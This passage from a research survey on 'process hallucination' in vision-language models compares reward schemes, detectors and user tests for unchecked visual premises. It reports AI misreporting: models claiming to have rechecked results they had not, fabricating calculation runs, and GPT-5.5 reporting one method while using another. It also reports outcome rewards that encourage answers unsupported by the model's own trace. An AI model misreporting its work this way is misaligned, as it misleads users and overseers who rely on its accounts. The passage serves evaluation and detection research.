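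Perceval reports no error when a model skips the check but its claim is true. The supplement to *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) instructs Perceval to report only clear errors or missing critical information and to pass "reasonable interpretations". In a sample verdict, it accepted that a photograph was possibly taken near a beach because of the bare ground, trees and sunny light. The claim "AB is a diameter" would pass easily at 180°.

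### Step verdicts that come from outcomes

VisualSPARK judges steps of mathematical reasoning, not claims about the image. In *Auditable Step Verification for Vision-Language Reasoning*, Ghasemlou trained it to write a short justification and then a verdict of correct or incorrect. The training labels came from a Monte Carlo method. Such methods typically have a model continue from a step many times and label the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer.

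Step labels based on whether continuations reach the correct answer have the same weakness as the outcome reward. When AB spans 180° of the circle, nearly every continuation from "AB is a diameter" reaches 55°, so the step is labeled correct. When AB spans 160°, most continuations fail, and the same step is labeled incorrect. Because the label only records whether the assumption led to the correct answer, a verifier that learned it perfectly would still accept an unchecked assumption that happened to be true.

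VisualSPARK's verdicts matched the labels well, with a macro-F1 score of 81.3% (an average over the two verdicts that balances missed cases against false alarms). Ghasemlou used the verdicts to weight votes when choosing among several responses to each of 7,980 problems. This produced about 420 more correct answers than taking a single response, a gain of 5.26 percentage points. Plain majority voting gained slightly more (the weighted vote achieved 98.6% of its gain), so the verdicts did not improve on counting votes. Their advantage is that the justification shows a reader which step the verifier rejected.

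### Rewarding a look at the right place

A reward can also depend on whether the model looked at the image. ViRL, the method in *From Illusion to Intention*, applies to models that can zoom in on part of an image while they reason. Each training question has a box around the region that contains the evidence. ViRL gives a positive reward for a zoom that overlaps the box well enough, a negative reward for a zoom to the wrong place, and a small penalty for superfluous zooms. A model that does not zoom gets no extra reward. The attention reward in V-STAR, by comparison, does not specify which part of the image matters.

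Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in several ways and tested the results on V\*.

| Training | Correct answers | Share of the evidence region covered by zooms | Zooms per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.4% | 28.2% | 2.65 |
| Outcome reward | 87.6% | No zooming | None |
| ViRL without separate credit for good and bad zooms | 88.9% | 78.2% | 1.17 |
| ViRL | 90.4% | 87.3% | 1.04 |

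When rewarded only for correct answers, the model stopped zooming altogether and still answered 87.6% correctly. Its early zooms had often landed in the wrong place and led to wrong answers, so avoiding them increased its reward. It still had the full image and may still have used it. Rewarding every zoom regardless of where it landed increased zooming but often lowered accuracy.

The model trained with ViRL answered about five more questions correctly than the one trained with the outcome reward, but the two differed more in where they looked. ViRL also scored higher than the base model on VLind, a test of reliance on language priors (76.1 against 67.4), but without a VLind score for the outcome reward, it is unclear how much of that gain comes from zooming.

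In the circle example, suppose zooming in on the label earns a bonus of 0.5, and only the response that reads the label zooms in. The rewards are then 1.5, 1, 1 and 0. ViRL subtracts the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation, which gives +0.63, +0.13, +0.13 and −0.88. The response that made the lucky assumption still gets a positive value, but a much smaller one than the response that read the label. If the other three responses had all zoomed in on the label and answered correctly, the lucky response would get −0.38 despite its correct answer.

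ViRL can therefore penalise a claim that is true but unchecked. However, it rewards the model for looking at the evidence without testing whether the model used it. A model could zoom in on the label, receive the bonus and still write "AB is a diameter" from background knowledge. ViRL would also withhold the bonus from a model that read the label correctly without zooming in.

The method needs a reference box for every question, and only 8,000 of the 200,000 examples that the researchers collected passed their filters. Training ran on eight A100 GPUs.

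### Ranking whole traces

Outcome rewards can even make a model's final answer less consistent with its reasoning trace. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which the trace derives −11 but the final answer is 10. The response earns full reward because 10 matches the answer key.

One study trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with an outcome reward alone and with three kinds of added supervision. A judge checked whether each reasoning trace supported its final answer. The results are averages over five benchmarks.

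| Training | Correct answers | Correct but not supported by the trace | Correct and supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 49.0% | 1.7% | 47.3% |
| Outcome reward | 53.6% | 6.2% | 47.4% |
| Plus a score for each step | 49.1% | 2.3% | 46.8% |
| Plus a separate score for each trace | 53.8% | 1.5% | 52.3% |
| Plus a ranking of correct traces | 55.9% | 1.2% | 54.7% |

The outcome reward raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but almost the same number of answers no longer followed from their traces. By the end of training, about 19% of all responses had an answer that did not match the trace, but in a separate comparison that used the same training data, the share was 8%.

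The paper's main result, a rise from 47.4% to 54.7% with ranking, concerns agreement between the reasoning trace and the answer. A process hallucination usually leaves that agreement intact.

The ranking itself is more relevant. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, receives all the correct responses to a question at once and ranks them, with ties allowed. If *K* responses are correct, each one's score is

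$$s_i = \frac{b_i + \tfrac{1}{2} c_i}{K - 1}$$

where *b* is the number of correct responses ranked below it and *c* the number tied with it. The method subtracts the average score and adds the result to the ordinary reward. Wrong responses still earn 0.

The judge is instructed to flag missing justification and penalise invalid assumptions, but it does not receive the image. In the circle example, one response reads the label and another invents a right-angle mark. Both cite the figure as their reason, and the judge cannot detect that the second reason is false. It could therefore tie these two and rank the bare assertion last.

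| Response | Ranking score minus average | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the label | +0.25 | 1.25 | +0.94 |
| Assumes a diameter | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.47 |
| Misdescribes the figure but answers correctly | +0.25 | 1.25 | +0.94 |
| Misdescribes the figure and answers wrongly | None | 0 | −1.41 |

Training now discourages the lucky assumption and strongly reinforces the invented mark, which is nearly the reverse of what PaLMR's gate does. A model could also escape the penalty by writing "the label is 180°" even if it had not read the label. If the judge considered all three correct responses equally good, each would again get an advantage of +0.58. A judge given both an image description and an instruction to penalise missing justification might catch both faults, but neither paper tests that combination.

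Ranking traces takes one call to the judge per question, instead of the eight needed to score them separately. When Jia and colleagues repeated the judging on the same responses, the rewards from ranking also varied 38% less than those from separate scoring.

### Which rewards could catch a true but unchecked claim?

| Method | What it rewards or penalises | Main extra cost | Treatment of the lucky "AB is a diameter" |
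|---|---|---|---|
| PaLMR | Withholds all reward from unfaithful traces | Image descriptions, references and a judge; steps 37.5% slower | Usually passes, because the claim is true |
| Perceval | Penalises the words of false claims | A trained checker that examines the image | Passes |
| VisualSPARK | Judges each step | A trained verifier and many sampled continuations | Passes, because the step leads to the right answer |
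| ViRL | Rewards zooming in on the evidence | A reference box for each question | Earns less than a response that looks |
| Ranking of traces | Favours better-justified correct traces | One judge call per question | Can lose, if the trace gives no reason |

Only ViRL and ranking could penalize a true statement that the model had not checked against the image. Both judge checking indirectly, ViRL by where the model zooms in and ranking by the justification it writes.

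Making the model state its visual premises does not solve the problem either. *Grounding the Score* (2026) has a model declare the visual fact behind each step, then compares these declarations with facts extracted from the image. This would expose the assumption about AB at 160°, where it is false. At 180°, the assumption matches the figure, so it passes even if the model never checked the image.

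A reward based on how changes to the image affect the answer comes closer to the definition of a checked step. *Evidence-RL* (2026) points out that audits of a trace can reward a guess from language priors as long as the explanation is consistent. During training, its method alters regions of the image and rewards answers whose probability depends on the relevant region. If the model assumes a diameter without checking the image, hiding the evidence for it should hardly change the probability of 55°, so the lucky answer would earn little reward. However, the method does not test each step that leads to the answer.

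Pairs of edited images could achieve something similar with an ordinary answer key. *SeePhys Pro* lists them among promising directions but does not test them as a remedy. In the circle example, a model would have to solve both the 180° figure and the 160° figure to earn any reward, so one that always assumed a diameter would earn nothing. TIDE also varies the image, but it teaches models to decline when the image does not suit the question. Here both figures would suit the question but have different answers. Someone would have to make each edit and work out the new answer, and the training would cover only the details they thought to change.

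## Why does the error read like sound reasoning, and how can it be caught?

A process hallucination is hard to notice because it looks like an ordinary observation and the sentences around it are sound. The table covers each sentence of the circle solution for the figure labelled 160°.

| Sentence in the trace | Kind of claim | Is it sound? |
|---|---|---|
| **"AB is a diameter."** | Observation about the figure | **No, the label reads 160°** |
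| "An angle that stands on a diameter is 90°." | Theorem | Yes |
| "So angle C is 90°." | Inference | Yes, given the first two sentences |
| "Angle A is 35°." | Observation about the figure | Yes |
| "Angle B is 180 − 90 − 35 = 55°." | Calculation | Yes, given the other sentences |

Only the first sentence contains the error. It has the same form as "Angle A is 35°", which did come from the figure, so readers can't tell from the wording which of the two statements is based on the image. The theorem makes the error more convincing because it is true and relevant, and readers tend to assume that someone who cites a theorem about diameters has seen a diameter in the figure.

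Tone does not help readers catch the error either. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session with Claude Fable 5 in September 2026. The model produced accurate tables from result files, but it also misdescribed what a script did and built an analysis on a structure it had not verified. It presented the invented claims as confidently as the measured numbers. The author found the invented claims only by challenging inconsistencies in the model's account and checking the source documents. This was a single session, but it shows that the problem is not limited to small models.

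### Scoring the steps that describe the image

*Journey Before Destination* checks a trace by separating its observations from its inferences. A judge, which is a second vision-language model, first describes the image in detail. It then splits the trace into steps and labels each one "perception" if it refers to what the image shows, or "reasoning" if it works from earlier steps. Only perception steps get a second label, "faithful" or "unfaithful". The resulting score is the unfaithful perception rate:

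$$\text{UPR} = \frac{\text{unfaithful perception steps}}{\text{all perception steps}}$$

One of the two perception steps in the circle solution is false, so its rate of unfaithful perception steps is 50%. If the label were 180°, the rate would be 0% even if the model had not checked the image, because a step only has to match the image to count as faithful.

To test the judges, two of the researchers annotated 300 traces. The traces averaged 5.7 steps, of which about 0.6 were unfaithful, or roughly nine acceptable steps for every unfaithful one. The best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, produced counts that closely matched the researchers' for perception steps (0.93, where 1 is perfect) but matched less closely for unfaithful steps (0.69 overall and only 0.56 on science questions). These figures compare totals for each trace, so a judge could match perfectly and still flag the wrong step.

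More accurate models do not always reason more faithfully. On MMVP, the benchmark of fine visual details, the researchers compared four 7-billion-parameter reasoning models. OpenVLThinker had the highest rate of unfaithful perception steps (11.8%) and also the highest accuracy (50.7%). MM-Eureka had the lowest unfaithful rate (6.9%) and the lowest accuracy (30.7%). Four models are too few to establish a trend, but ranking them by accuracy would not have identified the one with the most faithful traces.

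The researchers also tried to correct unfaithful steps as they occurred, without any training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked the trace, and when it found an unfaithful perception step, the original model had up to three attempts to rewrite that step before continuing.

| Model and benchmark | Unfaithful perception steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL, MMEvalPro | 13.4% → 4.8% | 78.7% → 82.8% |
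| ThinkLite-VL, HallusionBench | 22.0% → 7.9% | 55.3% → 64.3% |
| ThinkLite-VL, MMVP | 8.4% → 1.7% | 35.0% → 39.7% |
| OpenVLThinker, MMVP | 11.8% → 2.3% | 50.7% → 47.7% |
| Ocean-R1, MMVP | 8.2% → 1.4% | 41.3% → 41.7% |
| MM-Eureka, MMVP | 6.9% → 3.1% | 30.7% → 37.3% |

The traces became more faithful in every case, but accuracy did not always improve. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B did the checking instead of Claude, ThinkLite-VL's rate of unfaithful steps on MMVP fell to 2.1%, and its accuracy dropped from 35.0% to 32.0%. MMVP has only 300 questions, so that drop is nine answers. When ThinkLite-VL checked its own steps, the rate of unfaithful steps fell only to 6.5%.

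One Claude model did the checking and another scored the results, so any errors that both miss would make the correction look more effective than it was. The correction also often failed by its own standard. Of the 5,532 steps that Claude flagged, the first rewrite fixed 38% and three attempts fixed 60%. The researchers think the model could not extract the visual detail in the remaining cases, which would make them perceptual failures.

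### Sorting the errors in larger models

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MM-THEBench*, tested 14 reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on 1,340 questions about images and videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a step-by-step solution to each question, people corrected it, and Gemini turned the result into a checklist. A judge then used the solution and the checklist to look for three types of hallucination in the models' traces:

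- **Knowledge:** the model invents, misremembers or misapplies a fact from its training.
- **Perception:** the model misreads the image, invents something in it or ignores evidence it contains.
- **Reasoning:** the model takes an unsupported step or draws an invalid conclusion.

The claim "AB is a diameter" could count as a perception error, because the model ignored the label, or as a reasoning error, because nothing supports the step. This scheme therefore has no separate category for process hallucination.

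Fewer than 15% of traces with correct answers contained hallucinations, compared with more than 30% of traces with wrong answers. Perception errors on their own were only weakly related to wrong answers, while reasoning errors were more strongly related. Part of that stronger relation may come from the scoring. Every checklist includes a reasoning item on whether the reasoning is sufficient to support the final answer, and a trace with a wrong answer will tend to fail it.

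The visible traces of ten models covered 41–58% of the steps in the reference solutions, but only 17–26% of the steps the models wrote matched a reference step. Huang and colleagues take the gap between these scores and the models' accuracy as a sign that the traces do not explain how the models decided. That conclusion is too strong, because redundant steps and valid alternative routes also lower the scores.

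The judge, Qwen3-32B, receives only text, not the image. It could catch the diameter claim at 160° because the reference solution would mention the label. At 180°, the reference solution would also say that AB is a diameter, so an unchecked claim would match it. The figure of less than 15% therefore leaves out unchecked assumptions that happened to be correct. The traces of GPT-5, o3 and two Gemini models are hidden, so the judge scored the explanations in their replies, which may differ from the traces.

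### "I rechecked the figure"

Suppose the model adds, "I rechecked the figure, and AB is a diameter." This sentence makes claims about both the figure and what the model did, and either claim can be false even if the other is true. At 180°, AB is a diameter even if the model checked nothing. In the original solution, the model relies on an unchecked premise but never claims to have checked it.

If a model has a tool for zooming in on an image, readers can check a claim such as "I rechecked the figure" against the tool's log. Without such a tool, the model has no separate way to look again, because the visual tokens are among its inputs at every word. The only practical test is then to change the figure and see whether the sentence after the claim changes too.

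The forum post *Have others observed models claiming verification or rechecking* describes a model that calculated the mean of five numbers incorrectly and, when asked to recheck, replied that it had confirmed the result. The error became apparent only when the user asked for the steps of the recalculation.

Calculations done in code are easier to audit. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) had models solve 436 textbook problems by writing programs, which the researchers ran, and compared this with letting the models answer directly. They confirmed ten responses in which a model had completely fabricated running a calculation. Eight came from ClimateGPT, a specialised model, and two from Qwen-3.6-27B. They found none from frontier models, but they scanned for particular wording and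 could have missed fabrications phrased differently.

Frontier models did misreport their methods in subtler ways. One problem asked how emissions disperse on a "totally overcast night" and required Turner's coefficients. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.5 reported using them but calculated with a different set, Briggs's. Ran and colleagues describe this as making the answer appear compliant, but the mismatch alone is not evidence that the model aimed to do so.

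DeepSeek-V4-pro made a different error on the same problem. It classified the air as stable because it was night, although the problem stated full cloud cover, which makes night air neutral. This is a process hallucination in text, because the model relied on a rule of thumb instead of the stated condition. Catching this error requires checking the premise against the problem, while a log of the calculation is enough to catch GPT-5.5's false report of what it had done.

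### What automatic detectors need and how often they are right

Judges need only the trace and either the image or a reference solution, so they also work on commercial models if the trace is visible. Their reliability depends on the task. Li and colleagues, for example, found that judges were better at comparing two traces than at scoring one.

Other detectors need access to the network. One of them is the Prelim Attention Score (PAS) from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, based on how strongly a model attends to its own earlier output (the "prelim") when it names an object:

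$$s_{\text{prel}} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j} A_h(k, j)$$

Here *H* is the number of attention heads in the layer, *A*ₕ(*k*, *j*) is the weight that head *h* gives to token *j* when the model produces the object word *k*, and *j* runs over the words the model has already written. A high score suggests that the object came from the text rather than the image.

The researchers tested PAS on descriptions that three older models, each with 7 billion parameters, wrote of more than 10,000 photographs. Its average AUROC was 85.0%, compared with 80.3% for the best competing method, which measures attention to the image. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen invented object higher than a randomly chosen real one, and guessing would give 50%.

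Position in the text may explain some of PAS's success, because the share of attention that goes to earlier output tends to rise automatically as the text grows. *Journey Before Destination* cites earlier findings that hallucinations become more frequent as outputs get longer, so a score that rises with length would catch some of them. In a long reasoning trace, such a score could also flag a late step that correctly uses a label the model copied earlier.

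*Seeing Or Guessing?* (Clark, 2026), a news release from the laboratory, mentions medical images and engineering diagrams as possible future uses, but the evidence does not yet extend that far. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues tested only whether named objects were present in a photograph. They leave questions about images to future work, along with relations between objects, a category that includes "AB is a diameter."

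They also tested a detector that comes closer to the definition of a grounded step. It replaces the image with *L* other images and measures how much the logit *z* of the object word *y* falls when the original image *v* is missing:

$$D = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} z(y \mid v_i) - z(y \mid v)$$

If *D* is high, the model would have written the word almost as readily with other images. This detector's average AUROC was 82.2%, slightly below that of PAS, and it needs 20 or 80 extra runs of the model, depending on the dataset. But the test treats every mention of an object that is in the photograph as correct, even if the model only guessed it. A detector of process hallucinations should flag these lucky guesses, yet the test counts each such flag as a false alarm.

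Hidden-state detectors look for errors in the activations. Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, average the activations over each step of a written solution, which gives one vector per step. Their idea is that these vectors change steadily while the reasoning is correct and jump at the first error. A small network reads the sequence and gives each step *t* a probability of error *p*ₜ. The detector then reports the first step that reaches a threshold θ:

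$$\hat{\tau} = \min\{t : p_t \geq \theta\}$$

On ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions, the new detector had an AUROC of 75.0% and located the first error in 34.4% of cases, while a simple measure of the model's uncertainty located it in 46.3%. On three other datasets, the detector's AUROC was 79–97%. When the researchers trained it on one language model and applied it to another, its AUROC fell to 33–59%, which is about as good as guessing or worse. Alvarez and Baheri acknowledge that no detector of this kind is guaranteed to find an error whose activations look like those of correct reasoning. A habitual assumption such as the diameter may well be such an error.

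These tests used only text. *Journey Before Destination* tested three hidden-state detectors with images, and they scored between 9 and 25 out of 100 at finding unfaithful steps. The score is F1, which balances missed errors against false alarms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 97.8 as a judge, but it was graded against labels from Claude 4 Sonnet, whose agreement with people was only 0.69. The 97.8 therefore mostly shows that two related models agree.

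| Detector | Access needed | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the image | Trace and image | 0.69 agreement with people on the number of unfaithful steps | Accepts true claims that the model did not check |
| Prelim Attention Score | Attention weights | 85.0% AUROC | Tested only on objects in descriptions |
| Image swapping | Logits and many extra runs | 82.2% AUROC | Slow, and tested only on objects in descriptions |
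| Hidden-state detector | Activations and labelled training traces | Locates 34–97% of first errors, depending on the dataset | Fails on models it was not trained on |

Some of these results use human judgments as the standard, but the people who made them worked under favourable conditions. The annotators in *Journey Before Destination* were researchers who had the image and the trace side by side and knew what to look for. None of the three studies behind the table measures how often an ordinary reader notices an ungrounded step.

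### How a user can test a step

Someone using an ordinary chat product cannot inspect attention or activations but can change the image and ask again. The place to start is the observation on which the answer depends, in this case "AB is a diameter". The user can then test it in four ways, starting a new conversation each time so that the earlier trace cannot influence the result:

1. Ask for the location and reading of the deciding detail without mentioning the claim, for example, "Which angle at O has a label, and what does it read?" Compare the reply with the figure.
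2. Change the detail so that the correct answer changes, and ask the original question again.
3. Ask the question with no figure, or with a figure from another problem.
4. Repeat each test several times.

The table shows what the first two tests would reveal about three imaginary models. One reads the label and uses it, one can read it but always assumes a diameter, and one misreads 160° as 180°.

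| Test | Reads and uses the label | Assumes a diameter | Misreads 160° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for the label (160°) | 160° | 160° | 180° |
| Asked for angle B, label 160° | 65° | 55° | 55° |
| Asked for angle B, label 180° | 55° | 55° | 55° |
| Asked for angle B, label 100° | 95° | 55° | 95° |

Asking a model to read the label can reveal a misreading, but it cannot show that the original solution used the label, because the question points the model to it. The second model in the table reads the label correctly when asked and still gets angle B wrong.

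Changing the label is the most informative test. The user should work out in advance both the correct answer and the answer that the unchecked assumption would give. If the new label is 100°, a reply of exactly 55° is much stronger evidence that the model assumed a diameter than a different wrong number would be. The user should also redraw the figure to match the new label, because otherwise the two would conflict and the model could reasonably follow either.

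Ran and colleagues used the same approach on text. They changed one condition of a problem so that the usual method no longer applied, then predicted the wrong number that method would give. Each of the nine model configurations failed on between 3% and 36% of the altered problems whose originals it could solve. In the clearest case, seven of the nine returned exactly the predicted number.

If the answer changes correctly, the solution depended on that label in that run, though other steps may still be unchecked. If the answer does not change, the cause could be an assumption or a misreading, which is why the third label is useful.

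Removing the figure tests whether the model needs it to make a claim. A model that still writes "AB is a diameter" does not. A model that points out the missing figure passes, but it may still ignore the label when the figure is there.

Repeating a test helps catch the error because the same model may check in one run and not in the next. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026), Qwen3-32B had to answer questions about tables with one missing value, which it could look up with a single tool call. In 33 of 512 responses, it gave a definite answer without looking up the value, although the instructions prohibited assumptions. These failures occurred on 31 of the 256 questions, and on 29 of those the model failed in only one of two runs. If a model skips a check 30% of the time, a single run has a 70% chance of missing the problem, while ten independent runs have only about a 3% chance of all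 missing it.

Asking the model to think again may not fix an error that a test has exposed. Bronder continued each of the 33 failed conversations in three ways. A tool response with no useful information changed none of the answers, and neither did a value that supported the answer. A value that contradicted the answer made the model withdraw it in all 33 cases.

The experiment used artificial tasks, and a second model, Gemma 4, looked up the value every time, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. The advice is still easy to follow. In the circle problem, telling the model "The label on angle AOB is 160°" gives it information it can use to correct its answer, unlike asking "Are you sure?"
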